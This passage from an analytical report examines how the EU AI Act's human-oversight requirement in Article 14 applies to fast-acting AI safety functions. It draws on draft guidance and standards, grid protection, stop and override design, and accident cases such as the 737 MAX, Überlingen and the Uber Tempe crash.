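The most detailed guidance on Article 14 is a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, dated 10 December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The agency developed it with participants in the Spanish regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out compliance under supervision. AESIA adopts the expert group's view that intervention in every decision cycle is often not possible or desirable. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the stricter the verification and governance must be. A provider of a very fast safety function could use this to argue for replacing some intervention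 with better testing.

AESIA is stricter on the stop function. It reads point (e) as going further than point (d) and requiring a mechanism to deactivate the system, an associated procedure, or both. It also expects a person to be present at some point in the process in which the AI system intervenes. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, disagrees about the need for human presence and argues that Article 14 requires only that a person be able to override the system. AESIA's condition is easy to meet if "some point in the process" includes a control room that reviews events afterwards. Overall, its guide fits best with a system-level stop rather than human control of every action. AESIA intended to revise the guide after the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment of the Act.

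The European Commission has not yet said whether Article 14 requires intervention in real time. It says in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, and so does not affect whether the system falls within the uses listed in Annex III. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a person who must approve its output. The person's role can help only as evidence that the system performs a minor task, such as preparing material for a human decision. Under the draft, oversight is a requirement that follows from classification, and there is no rule on how quickly anyone must be able to intervene.

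The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments on this guidance and still described it as a draft in September. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission has also announced guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Those guidelines would be the natural place to explain what Article 14 means for a system that acts faster than a person can.

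### The draft European standard

A technical standard may provide an answer sooner. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the European drafts as of January 2026, when prEN 18229-1 covered human oversight, logging and transparency. Human oversight has since moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published that draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

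The draft described on the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of BSI, the British standards body, contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector.

The table of contents that DIN publishes shows that the drafters have taken up the problem of speed. These clauses are the most relevant to safety functions:

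| Clause | Heading or subject |
|---|---|
| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe |
| 5.2.4 | Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict |
| 5.3.2 to 5.3.4 | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring measures |
| 5.4.2 | Limitations on residual risk |
| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias |
| 5.7.2 to 5.7.5 | Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition |

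The most important clause is 5.2.4, whose heading shows that the committee expects some systems to act too fast for real-time intervention. The heading does not establish what providers of those systems must do. It is equally consistent with an exemption, a duty to compensate by other means, or a requirement to redesign the system. The list of categories of oversight measures also includes retrospective review, but this does not settle whether such review can ever be sufficient alone.

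The presumption of conformity will apply once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard will not bind the Court of Justice, and a provider may choose another way to comply. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards bodies are aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, and that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote.

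### Grid protection as a test

Electricity grid protection is a hard case for both readings because it acts in milliseconds and Article 14 can apply to it directly. If a tree falls on a high-voltage line, the short circuit can damage equipment and destabilise the wider grid. Protective devices detect the fault and open circuit breakers to disconnect, or "trip", the line. Suppose a line has to trip within 100 milliseconds, and a grid operator uses an AI system to recognise faults that older devices miss.

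In the draft guidelines, the Commission counts an AI system as a safety component of critical infrastructure if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and so prevents or limits harm to people or property. The Commission describes one such system as triggering a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. Its examples for electricity supply do not include AI that trips a power line, but such AI fits that description well.

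The system is high-risk only if it is used by a body that a member state has identified as a critical entity. The Commission does not require these bodies to tell suppliers their status, so a provider may have to design for Article 14 without knowing whether it applies. The Commission also wants the assessment to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A grid operator who puts conventional protection behind the AI might therefore take the AI out of the high-risk class, and so out of Article 14. This rewards good engineering, but it could also remove the oversight duty from a system that can still disconnect healthy lines by mistake.

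The draft's examples of advisory systems are hard to reconcile. An AI system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, but one that warns the control centre of an impending outage is not, because the Commission regards it as one precaution among several. A system that trips lines itself is easier to classify because it does not leave the protective action to an operator.

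Assuming that Article 14 applies, an operator's powers depend on how much time has passed since the fault:

| Time after the fault | What happens | Ability under paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 milliseconds | The AI system detects the fault and trips the line | None that a person could use |
| Minutes | An operator checks the line and reconnects it if it is healthy | Reverse the output, point (d) |
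| Minutes to hours | An operator notices repeated false trips and takes the AI out of service | Interrupt the system, point (e) |
| Days | Engineers study recordings of the event | Monitor and interpret, points (a) and (c) |

The action-by-action version of the strict reading fails this test. If the AI had to give an operator ten seconds to object, the short circuit would last about a hundred times longer than the line can tolerate. The provider would have to abandon the AI system, and the grid operator would probably install a conventional relay with fixed thresholds instead. That relay would not be an AI system, so it could trip the same line at the same speed without any oversight under Article 14. The rule would in effect ban protection based on trained models, and nothing in Article 14 suggests that the legislators intended such a ban. Someone who favours the strict reading could still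 accept this result, because fixed thresholds are more predictable than a trained model.

A system-level stop is feasible if something else protects the line while the AI is off. Suppose that the lines suffer ten faults a year, that the AI misses one fault in 1,000, and that older protection misses one in 100. The expected number of additional missed faults for each day without the AI is:

(10 ÷ 365) × (0.01 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00025

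That is about one additional missed fault for every 4,000 days. If the AI has started to disconnect healthy lines several times a day, an operator should clearly switch it off. Without any fallback, every fault during the shutdown would be a missed one:

(10 ÷ 365) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.027

There is now one additional missed fault for every 37 days, and the operator has a much harder choice. Stopping the AI would not bring the grid to a safe state, so the provider would not have met point (e) as written.

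The proportionate reading seems to excuse the provider from including a stop function in that second case, since a stop that increases risk is neither appropriate nor proportionate. This would allow a provider to leave out the fallback and then cite its absence as the reason for having no stop function. The best reply is Article 9(5), which requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Grid operators already know how to install conventional protection, so the provider should be able to rely on the danger of stopping only if a fallback is not feasible. With that limit, the proportionate reading and the system-level version of the strict reading lead to the same design for most grid protection.

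Under either reading, human oversight mainly protects against errors that repeat or develop slowly. If the AI misses a fault, the damage may be complete before anyone in the control room sees an alarm, and only another automatic device can help. If the AI wrongly trips one line, the operator can reconnect it within minutes. But if it wrongly trips several lines within a few seconds, the remaining lines may overload before the operator has understood the first event.

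Sharma and Pursiainen propose a similar division of labour. They accept full automation where people are too slow, but would require human approval before a system restores service or reconfigures the grid, because an error there could cause major harm.

### Automation bias and blame

An operator who could stop the AI may still fail to do so. Under point (b), providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" where a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. That phrase is not mainly aimed at systems that trip lines by themselves, but the bias can still affect the person watching one, who has to judge from the system's own data whether a malfunction or a real storm caused an unusual series of trips.

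Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians were making diagnoses, not supervising a machine, so the figure does not apply to a control room. But the experiment shows that trained professionals with time to look at an image can still follow a wrong output.

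Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names no psychological bias other than automation bias, although overseers probably have several. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They also find a mismatch in responsibility, because the provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload, training and job design contribute to it. The provider of a grid protection system, for example, can put a warning in the manual but has little influence over how many other screens the operator is watching.

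Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias itself, and propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on it. They expect enforcement to be difficult because it is often unclear what an unbiased overseer would have decided. This is a serious problem for loans or job applications, but it should be less serious for many safety functions, since engineers can usually establish afterwards whether there was a fault on the line. They would still have to work out whether the operator missed the system's error because of the bias or because the display was confusing.

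The legal scholar Melanie Fink has raised the concern that, under Article 14, overseers may be blamed for failures they lacked the time or information to prevent. After a blackout, investigators could find that a named operator had the required training, formal authority and a working stop button. They could easily conclude that the operator should have acted, even if the AI had disconnected six lines in four seconds.

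AESIA's guide shows how this can happen. It says that final responsibility for an AI system's actions lies with people at the provider and at the organisation using the system. In its discussion of automation bias, it also tells the people who interact with the system that they are responsible for a prediction or decision. That is reasonable for an official who has an afternoon to consider an application for aid, but not for someone who learns of a decision only after the breaker has opened. A provider could reduce the danger by stating in the instructions which failures the overseer can prevent and how much time each allows. For failures the overseer cannot prevent, the instructions should name the technical measure that protects against them.

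### Checking whether oversight is effective

Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a stop button on the control panel does not prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This method is familiar and takes few resources, but an overseer could pass every item and still never notice a malfunction in time.

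In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare interfaces, training programmes or working conditions. Such studies need expertise in psychology and experimental design, and results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for instance whether to do so after every software update or change of staff.

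Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best possible one. Bauer argues that a regulator can observe that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot see directly whether that person would be able to override the system when it matters.

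Safety functions are in some ways easier to test than systems that assess people. A false trip has a time, a location and usually a clear cause, whereas experts may disagree about whether a credit score was fair. But real failures are rare, so a company would have to wait years to learn much from them. AESIA recommends giving AI systems a forced error mode, which produces deliberate mistakes to test whether people trust the output too much. This can work in normal use for loan recommendations if someone catches the error before it affects an applicant. In a live protection system, a deliberate mistake could disconnect a healthy line, so the test would have to run on a simulator.

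A useful trial for grid protection would measure how long operators take to recognise that the AI is malfunctioning, and how many lines it would disconnect in the meantime. Suppose a faulty system trips one healthy line every four minutes and the grid can lose three before others overload. The operators have to recognise the pattern and take the system out of service before the fourth trip, which comes twelve minutes after the first. If they typically need twenty minutes, the stop function works but does not provide effective oversight. The trial should also include real storms in which the AI correctly trips many lines, since an operator who switches it off then removes the protection when the grid needs it most.

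## Stopping, overriding and switching off a safety function

Article 14 uses verbs such as "intervene", "interrupt", "override" and "reverse" to cover acts that affect safety differently, so engineers have to separate these acts. For example, an operator who switches off grid protection during a storm and one who trips a line by hand are both intervening, but only the second adds protection.

### Five ways to intervene

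In the version of the blade machine with a camera, a trained model recognises a hand near the blade and the machine brakes. An operator could intervene in five ways:

- Trigger the safety function by hand: the operator presses a button and the blade brakes, although the camera has seen nothing.
- Stop the hazardous process: the operator shuts down the whole machine through a circuit that does not involve the camera.
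- Cancel one protective action: the blade starts to brake, and the operator keeps it turning because the camera has mistaken a rag for a hand.
- Disable the function for a period: the operator turns the camera off for five minutes.
- Reverse the effect afterwards: the operator checks the stopped machine and restarts it.

Suppose the model misses one hand in 500.

| Act | Assumption | Chance that the blade does not stop for a hand |
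|---|---|---|
| None | The camera works alone | 0.002 |
| Triggering the brake or stopping the machine | A colleague notices one missed hand in ten in time | 0.0018 |
| Cancelling | The operator wrongly cancels one real stop in 100 | 0.012 |
| Disabling | The camera is off for five minutes in an eight-hour shift | 0.012 |
| Reversing | The operator restarts only when the blade is clear | 0.002 |

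Letting a colleague trigger the brake or stop the machine adds only a little safety, because the colleague has so little time to act. The camera still protects as well as before. Stopping the machine through a separate circuit also works when the camera's circuit has failed.

Cancelling and disabling each make it about six times as likely that a hand will be unprotected. The figure for disabling is probably too low, because it assumes that hands come near the blade evenly throughout the shift. People tend to disable a function when it gets in their way, and this one does so most during cleaning. If half of all reaches towards the blade happened during the five minutes of cleaning, the chance of a hand being unprotected would rise to about 0.5.

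Reversing the activation of a safety function leaves the protection unchanged. It is an easy remedy for a false stop that interrupts work for a minute, but it cannot undo an injury. People who can easily reverse a false activation have less reason to want the power to cancel it.

### The emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. It defines an emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, the machine or the work in progress. The function must be available at all times and override all others, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. After an emergency stop, the machine stays stopped until someone resets it, and the reset itself must not restart it.

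ISO also says people should be able to press the button without first considering the effects. This is reasonable only because the designer has already considered them and made sure that the stop creates no additional hazards.

An emergency stop is a "complementary protective measure", which designers may not substitute for safeguards or other safety functions. An earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 1996) already treated it as a backup. It works only after somebody notices the danger and reaches the button, and the person in danger may be unable to do either.

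The stop button is still useful on a well-guarded machine because it covers events the designer did not foresee. The camera detects hands, but an operator can also stop the machine because of smoke, a strange noise or a colleague's sleeve caught in the drive belt.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how they work on a robot:

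| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot loses power immediately |
| 1 | The robot stops under control, then loses power |
| 2 | The robot stops under control and keeps its power |

According to *Stop Category*, a guide by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode.

A category 1 stop can be safer than a category 0 stop, because a machine whose power has been cut can still injure someone while it coasts to a standstill. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns machine builders about this hazard. If the blade machine uses its motor as the brake, cutting the power at once would also cut the braking, and the blade might coast for eight seconds. A category 1 stop keeps the power on for the one second that braking takes. This depends on the motor and its controls working, so if they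 have failed, a spring-loaded brake that needs no power is better.

ISO notes that other equipment, such as a magnetic chuck, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The chuck holds a piece of metal in place while the machine works on it, and the piece could fly off if the chuck lost power too early.

The designer of an AI safety function also has to decide what the stop button should stop. Under Article 14, the button must bring the AI system to a halt in a safe state. On the blade machine, a button that shut down only the camera's software would leave the blade turning without protection. The designer could instead make the blade stop whenever the software stops.

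### Systems with no safe "off"

Switching off a ventilator creates an emergency within minutes for a patient who cannot breathe without it. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. ISO 13850 does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so designers of such machines have to work out another safe state.

Suppose an AI system adjusts the pressure and rate of each breath the ventilator delivers. A nurse can stop the AI without stopping the ventilator, which can then return to fixed settings that a doctor chose for that patient and sound an alarm. Keeping the AI's last settings would be riskier, since they may be the reason the nurse stopped it. If the ventilator itself fails, staff can pump air by hand with a bag, but that is safe only while somebody stays at the bedside to do it.

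In an automated car, the AI system that should stop is also driving, so it first has to get the car out of traffic. Vehicle engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the car slows evenly from 120 km/h to a standstill on the hard shoulder over 20 seconds, it covers about 330 metres. Its sensors, steering and brakes have to work throughout, perhaps despite the fault that made it stop. A category 1 stop similarly needs power until the machine has reached its safe state.

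An aircraft cannot halt until it lands. Its pilots can switch off an automatic function and fly by hand, but this leaves the aircraft in a safe state only if they can control it without the function.

"Come to a halt in a safe state" can therefore mean falling back to simpler control, handing over to a person, or completing a manoeuvre before stopping. The provider has to determine what takes over, how long it can continue, and what must keep working during the change. One button can start the whole sequence, so the overseer does not have to plan it in an emergency.

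### When an override helps

A power to cancel protective actions helps if people use it mainly on false activations, such as a stop for a rag. Whether it does more good than harm depends on five quantities:

- f is the share of activations that are false.
- h is the chance that the person cancels a false activation.
- a is the chance that the person cancels a true one.
- Hf is the harm from a false activation that nobody cancels.
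- Hm is the harm from a true activation that somebody cancels.

The average net benefit for each activation is:

f·h·Hf − (1 − f)·a·Hm

Suppose a person cancels 60% of false activations and 5% of true ones, and that cancelling a true one does 20 times as much harm as letting a false one run. So h = 0.6, a = 0.05, Hf = 1 and Hm = 20. If 5% of activations are false, the result is:

0.05 × 0.6 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = −0.92

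If 90% are false, it is:

0.9 × 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = +0.44

The person is equally good at telling false activations from true ones in both cases, but the override does harm on the reliable function and helps on the unreliable one. With these values it breaks even when 62.5% of activations are false. That share depends heavily on how the two harms compare:

| Hm ÷ Hf | Possible example | Share of false activations above which the override helps |
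|---|---|---|
| 1 | Braking in dense, fast traffic, where a false activation can also kill | 7.7% |
| 20 | The illustration above | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | The blade machine, where a false stop costs a minute and a cancelled true stop may cost a hand | 98.8% |

Disabling a function has the same effect as cancelling every activation, so h and a both equal 1. With Hm at 20, disabling it helps only if more than 95.2% of activations are false. If 90% are false, the result is −1.1, so careful cancelling would still be better than switching the function off. The same threshold applies to an overseer who has no time to look and can only guess, because h then equals a.

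Signal detection theory, from psychology, explains why it is hard to improve h and a together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person must distinguish an AI system's errors from its correct outputs. The paper separates sensitivity, how well the person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. In the override formula, h is the rate of correct detections and a is the rate of false alarms.

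Telling a person to override less often changes only their response bias, so h and a both fall. Suppose the person from the example becomes cautious enough to cancel only one true activation in 1,000. Under the standard signal detection model, with the same sensitivity, h falls from 0.6 to about 0.12. If 5% of activations are false, the net benefit is about −0.01, so the override does almost no net harm but doesn't help overall. To make it useful, the provider has to improve the person's sensitivity, for example with better information or more time.

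In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break monitoring into three parts. The right cues must be available in time, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. The researchers also say that whether intervening is feasible depends partly on the harm an incorrect intervention could do.

An experiment on heart sounds found a pattern similar to the one the formula predicts. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%.

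When the AI was 90% accurate, the participants were only 81% accurate, so overruling it made the results worse. When the AI was always wrong, they were 58% accurate, far better than the AI alone. Asking half of them to commit to their own classification before seeing the AI's did not improve performance overall.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. This is a serious problem for any override, because an overseer should cancel more often when f rises but may not notice the rise. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond in a fast emergency. They would probably have done worse with only seconds to decide.

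### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots needed to stop an automatic function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and did not manage to. MCAS used conventional software. Boeing added it to improve the aircraft's handling in manual flight at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle. It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was closer to a handling aid than to a safety function, but its failure could endanger people.

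On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor was off by 21 degrees. MCAS, an automatic trim system, relied on that sensor alone, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds, and the stabiliser setting fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The crew trimmed the nose up for five seconds, which raised the setting to only 4.7. MCAS then activated repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

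Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the day before. They landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric trim. Disabling the function this way stopped the repeated activations, whereas cancelling a single activation gave the pilots only a short pause.

The crew of flight 610 had the same switches but did not recognise the problem. Their manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and the aircraft had no working alert for disagreement between its angle-of-attack sensors. They were also handling several other alerts and frequent radio calls. Boeing had followed official US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

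MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, also because of false data from the left sensor. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* says the crew found it increasingly difficult, and finally impossible, to counter the nose-down movement. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause of the crash.

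The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disagreed with parts of that report. It concluded that the sensor had lost its vane after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and pointed out that Boeing had told all operators about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB also held that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the existing procedures. Regulators had told airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions to pilots but had not required formal training.

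In the override formula, f was close to 1 because the broken sensor made almost every activation false, so stopping MCAS was clearly right. The investigators disagreed about how high h should have been, that is, how reliably a competent crew would have stopped it. The crew on the day before the Lion Air crash did stop it. But an override that depends on recognising an unfamiliar fault within seconds is too weak to be the main protection against a single bad sensor.

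Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser too far for pilots to counter with the control column. These changes helped pilots without requiring them to react faster.

### The Überlingen collision

At Überlingen in southern Germany, pilots acted against a collision-avoidance system that was working correctly. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigators (BFU) reconstructed the final minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

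Both aircraft had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if there is a risk of collision, instructs them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that they instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so its protection depends on both crews following its instructions.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
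|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend; the Tupolev crew begins to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
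| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

A co-pilot in the Tupolev, who had no official role on that flight, twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller was alone at two workstations and also handling a delayed aircraft on another frequency. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know this. He thought he had resolved the conflict and turned back to the other aircraft.

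The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also acted. It assumed that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Either protection alone would therefore probably have been enough, but both aircraft descended because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

The Tupolev's pilots had conflicting guidance. The aircraft's manual treated air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but the operator's rules prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The international rules let pilots use their own judgement. The BFU considered this freedom incompatible with the system, because a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS has. At night, with the aircraft closing at about 365 metres a second, neither crew could have avoided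 the collision by sight.

TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite, but it did not do so here because the strict conditions for a reversal were not met. The designers had made the conditions strict to prevent frequent changes of instruction, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either aircraft's TCAS. The instruction to climb was correct, so overriding it could only do harm.

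### Asking for protection and cancelling it

These cases suggest an asymmetric rule: people may always ask for more protection, but may cancel it only under set conditions. ONR's principles for starting and switching off safety systems in nuclear plants already resemble this. Reasonable conditions for cancelling would be:

- Evidence from outside the function, such as a second sensor, suggests that the activation is false.
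- The person has enough time to check that evidence.
- The cancellation covers one action or a short period and then ends by itself.
- Something else protects against the hazard in the meantime.

The blade machine fits this rule well. Anyone may press the emergency stop, but the operator may turn the camera off only while a closed cover keeps hands away from the blade. The camera comes back on when the cover opens.

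Lion Air flight 610 shows that the conditions for cancelling a safety function can also be too strict. The two sensors disagreed, which was evidence of a fault, but the crew received no alert. A cancellation that expired automatically would have made matters worse, because MCAS kept reactivating. A time limit suits a temporary problem, such as dust on a camera, but after a lasting fault the function should stay off until somebody has repaired it. Judging by the break-even figures, cancelling should also be easier where a false activation can be deadly.

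Überlingen is a harder case because the controller was asking for more protection. On the blade machine, requests for protection cannot conflict, since they all stop the blade. But two aircraft can avoid each other by climbing or descending, so a second protective instruction can defeat the first. People can therefore be free to ask for more protection only if protective actions cannot counteract each other. Otherwise, somebody has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

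BFU recommended giving TCAS that priority. Pilots should follow its instructions immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception lets a crew decline to climb or descend, which still leaves the other aircraft's manoeuvre some chance of working, whereas flying in the opposite direction can cancel out both manoeuvres.

Triggering a safety function can also be dangerous when stopping is unsafe. On some railways, passengers can request an emergency stop at any time, but the driver can delay the braking and choose where to stop, so that a burning train does not stop in a tunnel.

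If a function acts within a second, nobody has time to check the conditions for cancelling it, so the designer has to build that check into the function, as Boeing did when it made MCAS compare two sensors. People can still take a faulty function out of service between activations, provided they have a way to find out that it has become unreliable.

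## Automated vehicles

In most cars, the person who might override a safety function can reach the brake pedal but often has only a second or two to act. Regulators have therefore had to specify in detail what the driver can interrupt, when the car should hand over control, and what it should do if nobody responds. They wrote most of these rules without reference to Article 14.

### The AI Act's route to vehicles

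Because road vehicles are Section B products, Article 14 does not bind their manufacturers directly. Under Article 2(2), as amended in July 2026, only Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to a high-risk AI system in a car. Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes, also apply, but only where vehicle law has already integrated the Act's requirements.

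Article 14 of the EU AI Act can still affect cars through two amendments to vehicle law. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when adopting implementing acts under the vehicle safety regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. Article 107 imposes the same duty for delegated acts under the type-approval regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/858.

The Commission adopted two relevant acts a few months before these duties began to apply in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, dated 3 March 2026, sets rules for cars that park themselves. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188*, dated 23 March 2026, widens the approval of driver assistance and self-parking systems. They rest on the same two legal powers that Articles 109 and 107 now govern, but neither mentions the AI Act in its recitals, so the first vehicle rule written with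 Article 14 in mind is probably still to come. Recital 27 of the July amendment says only that sector laws will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

Article 14's oversight requirement might affect cars sooner through road tests. Under Article 60a, member states can allow real-world testing to check whether a vehicle's AI system meets Articles 8 to 15.

This route also has a gap, because most rules on what a driver can override are in UN regulations. Countries negotiate these in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, and the Council of the EU sets the EU's position there. Amendments to all three UN regulations discussed below were up for adoption in June 2026. Article 109 binds the Commission when it adopts implementing acts, but its text does not cover votes in Geneva. The EU could therefore accept a UN rule on overriding an AI system without anyone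 comparing it with Article 14.

### Emergency braking

UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking systems in cars and light vans. EU law requires these systems in new cars. The car brakes without the driver's approval, but the driver must be able to interrupt the braking. Any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency can serve as the interruption, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or operating the indicator. The manufacturer chooses which actions interrupt the braking and lists them for the technical service that tests the car.

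The regulation lets the driver easily cancel a single protective action but makes it harder to switch the function off for a whole journey. If the manufacturer provides a switch, the driver has to take at least two deliberate actions to turn the function off and cannot do so above 10 km/h. The function comes back on the next time the car starts.

The power to cancel automatic braking is more useful at higher speeds. A car braking at 9 m/s² from 50 km/h stops within 11 metres and about 1.5 seconds, and the driver would need much of that time to realise that the road ahead is clear. From 130 km/h, the same braking takes 4 seconds. Cancelling it after one second limits the loss of speed to about 32 km/h, which could prevent a collision from behind.

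The regulation lets drivers override the system even when they are wrong, so somebody who panics and presses the wrong pedal can cancel a correct activation. Whether the override does more good than harm therefore depends, as in the override formula, on the share of activations that are unnecessary. Manufacturers can influence that share when they decide how readily the car brakes.

### Systems the driver must supervise

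UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods. The driver remains responsible, has to watch the road throughout, and can take over at any time by steering or braking.

Because safety depends on an attentive driver, the regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver, who oversees the AI system. If the driver's hands or eyes are away from the task for too long, the car gives increasingly intense warnings. If the driver still does not respond, the car stops.

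These systems are about to become more common in Europe. Under the delegated regulation of March 2026, which the European Commission published on 2 June, manufacturers can obtain EU approval for an unlimited number of cars with such systems. Manufacturers do not have to fit them, but any they fit must meet Regulation 171.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen when the main safeguard is a person watching. An experimental automated car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The person in the driving seat was a paid operator, but had much the same job as a driver under Regulation 171.

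The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes several times, and the system does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its response for one second |
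| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms, and it relied on the operator to deal with real hazards. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, so the operator had in effect replaced two automatic protections.

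The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. At about 70 km/h, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. The process safety time was therefore long enough for an attentive operator, so the Tempe crash was a failure of vigilance more than of reaction speed.

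The NTSB also criticised Uber for reducing the crew from two operators to one and for rarely checking the recordings from cameras facing the operators. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The outcome resembles what Fink fears under Article 14, although this operator could have prevented the crash by doing the job as instructed, unlike an operator who has only seconds of warning.

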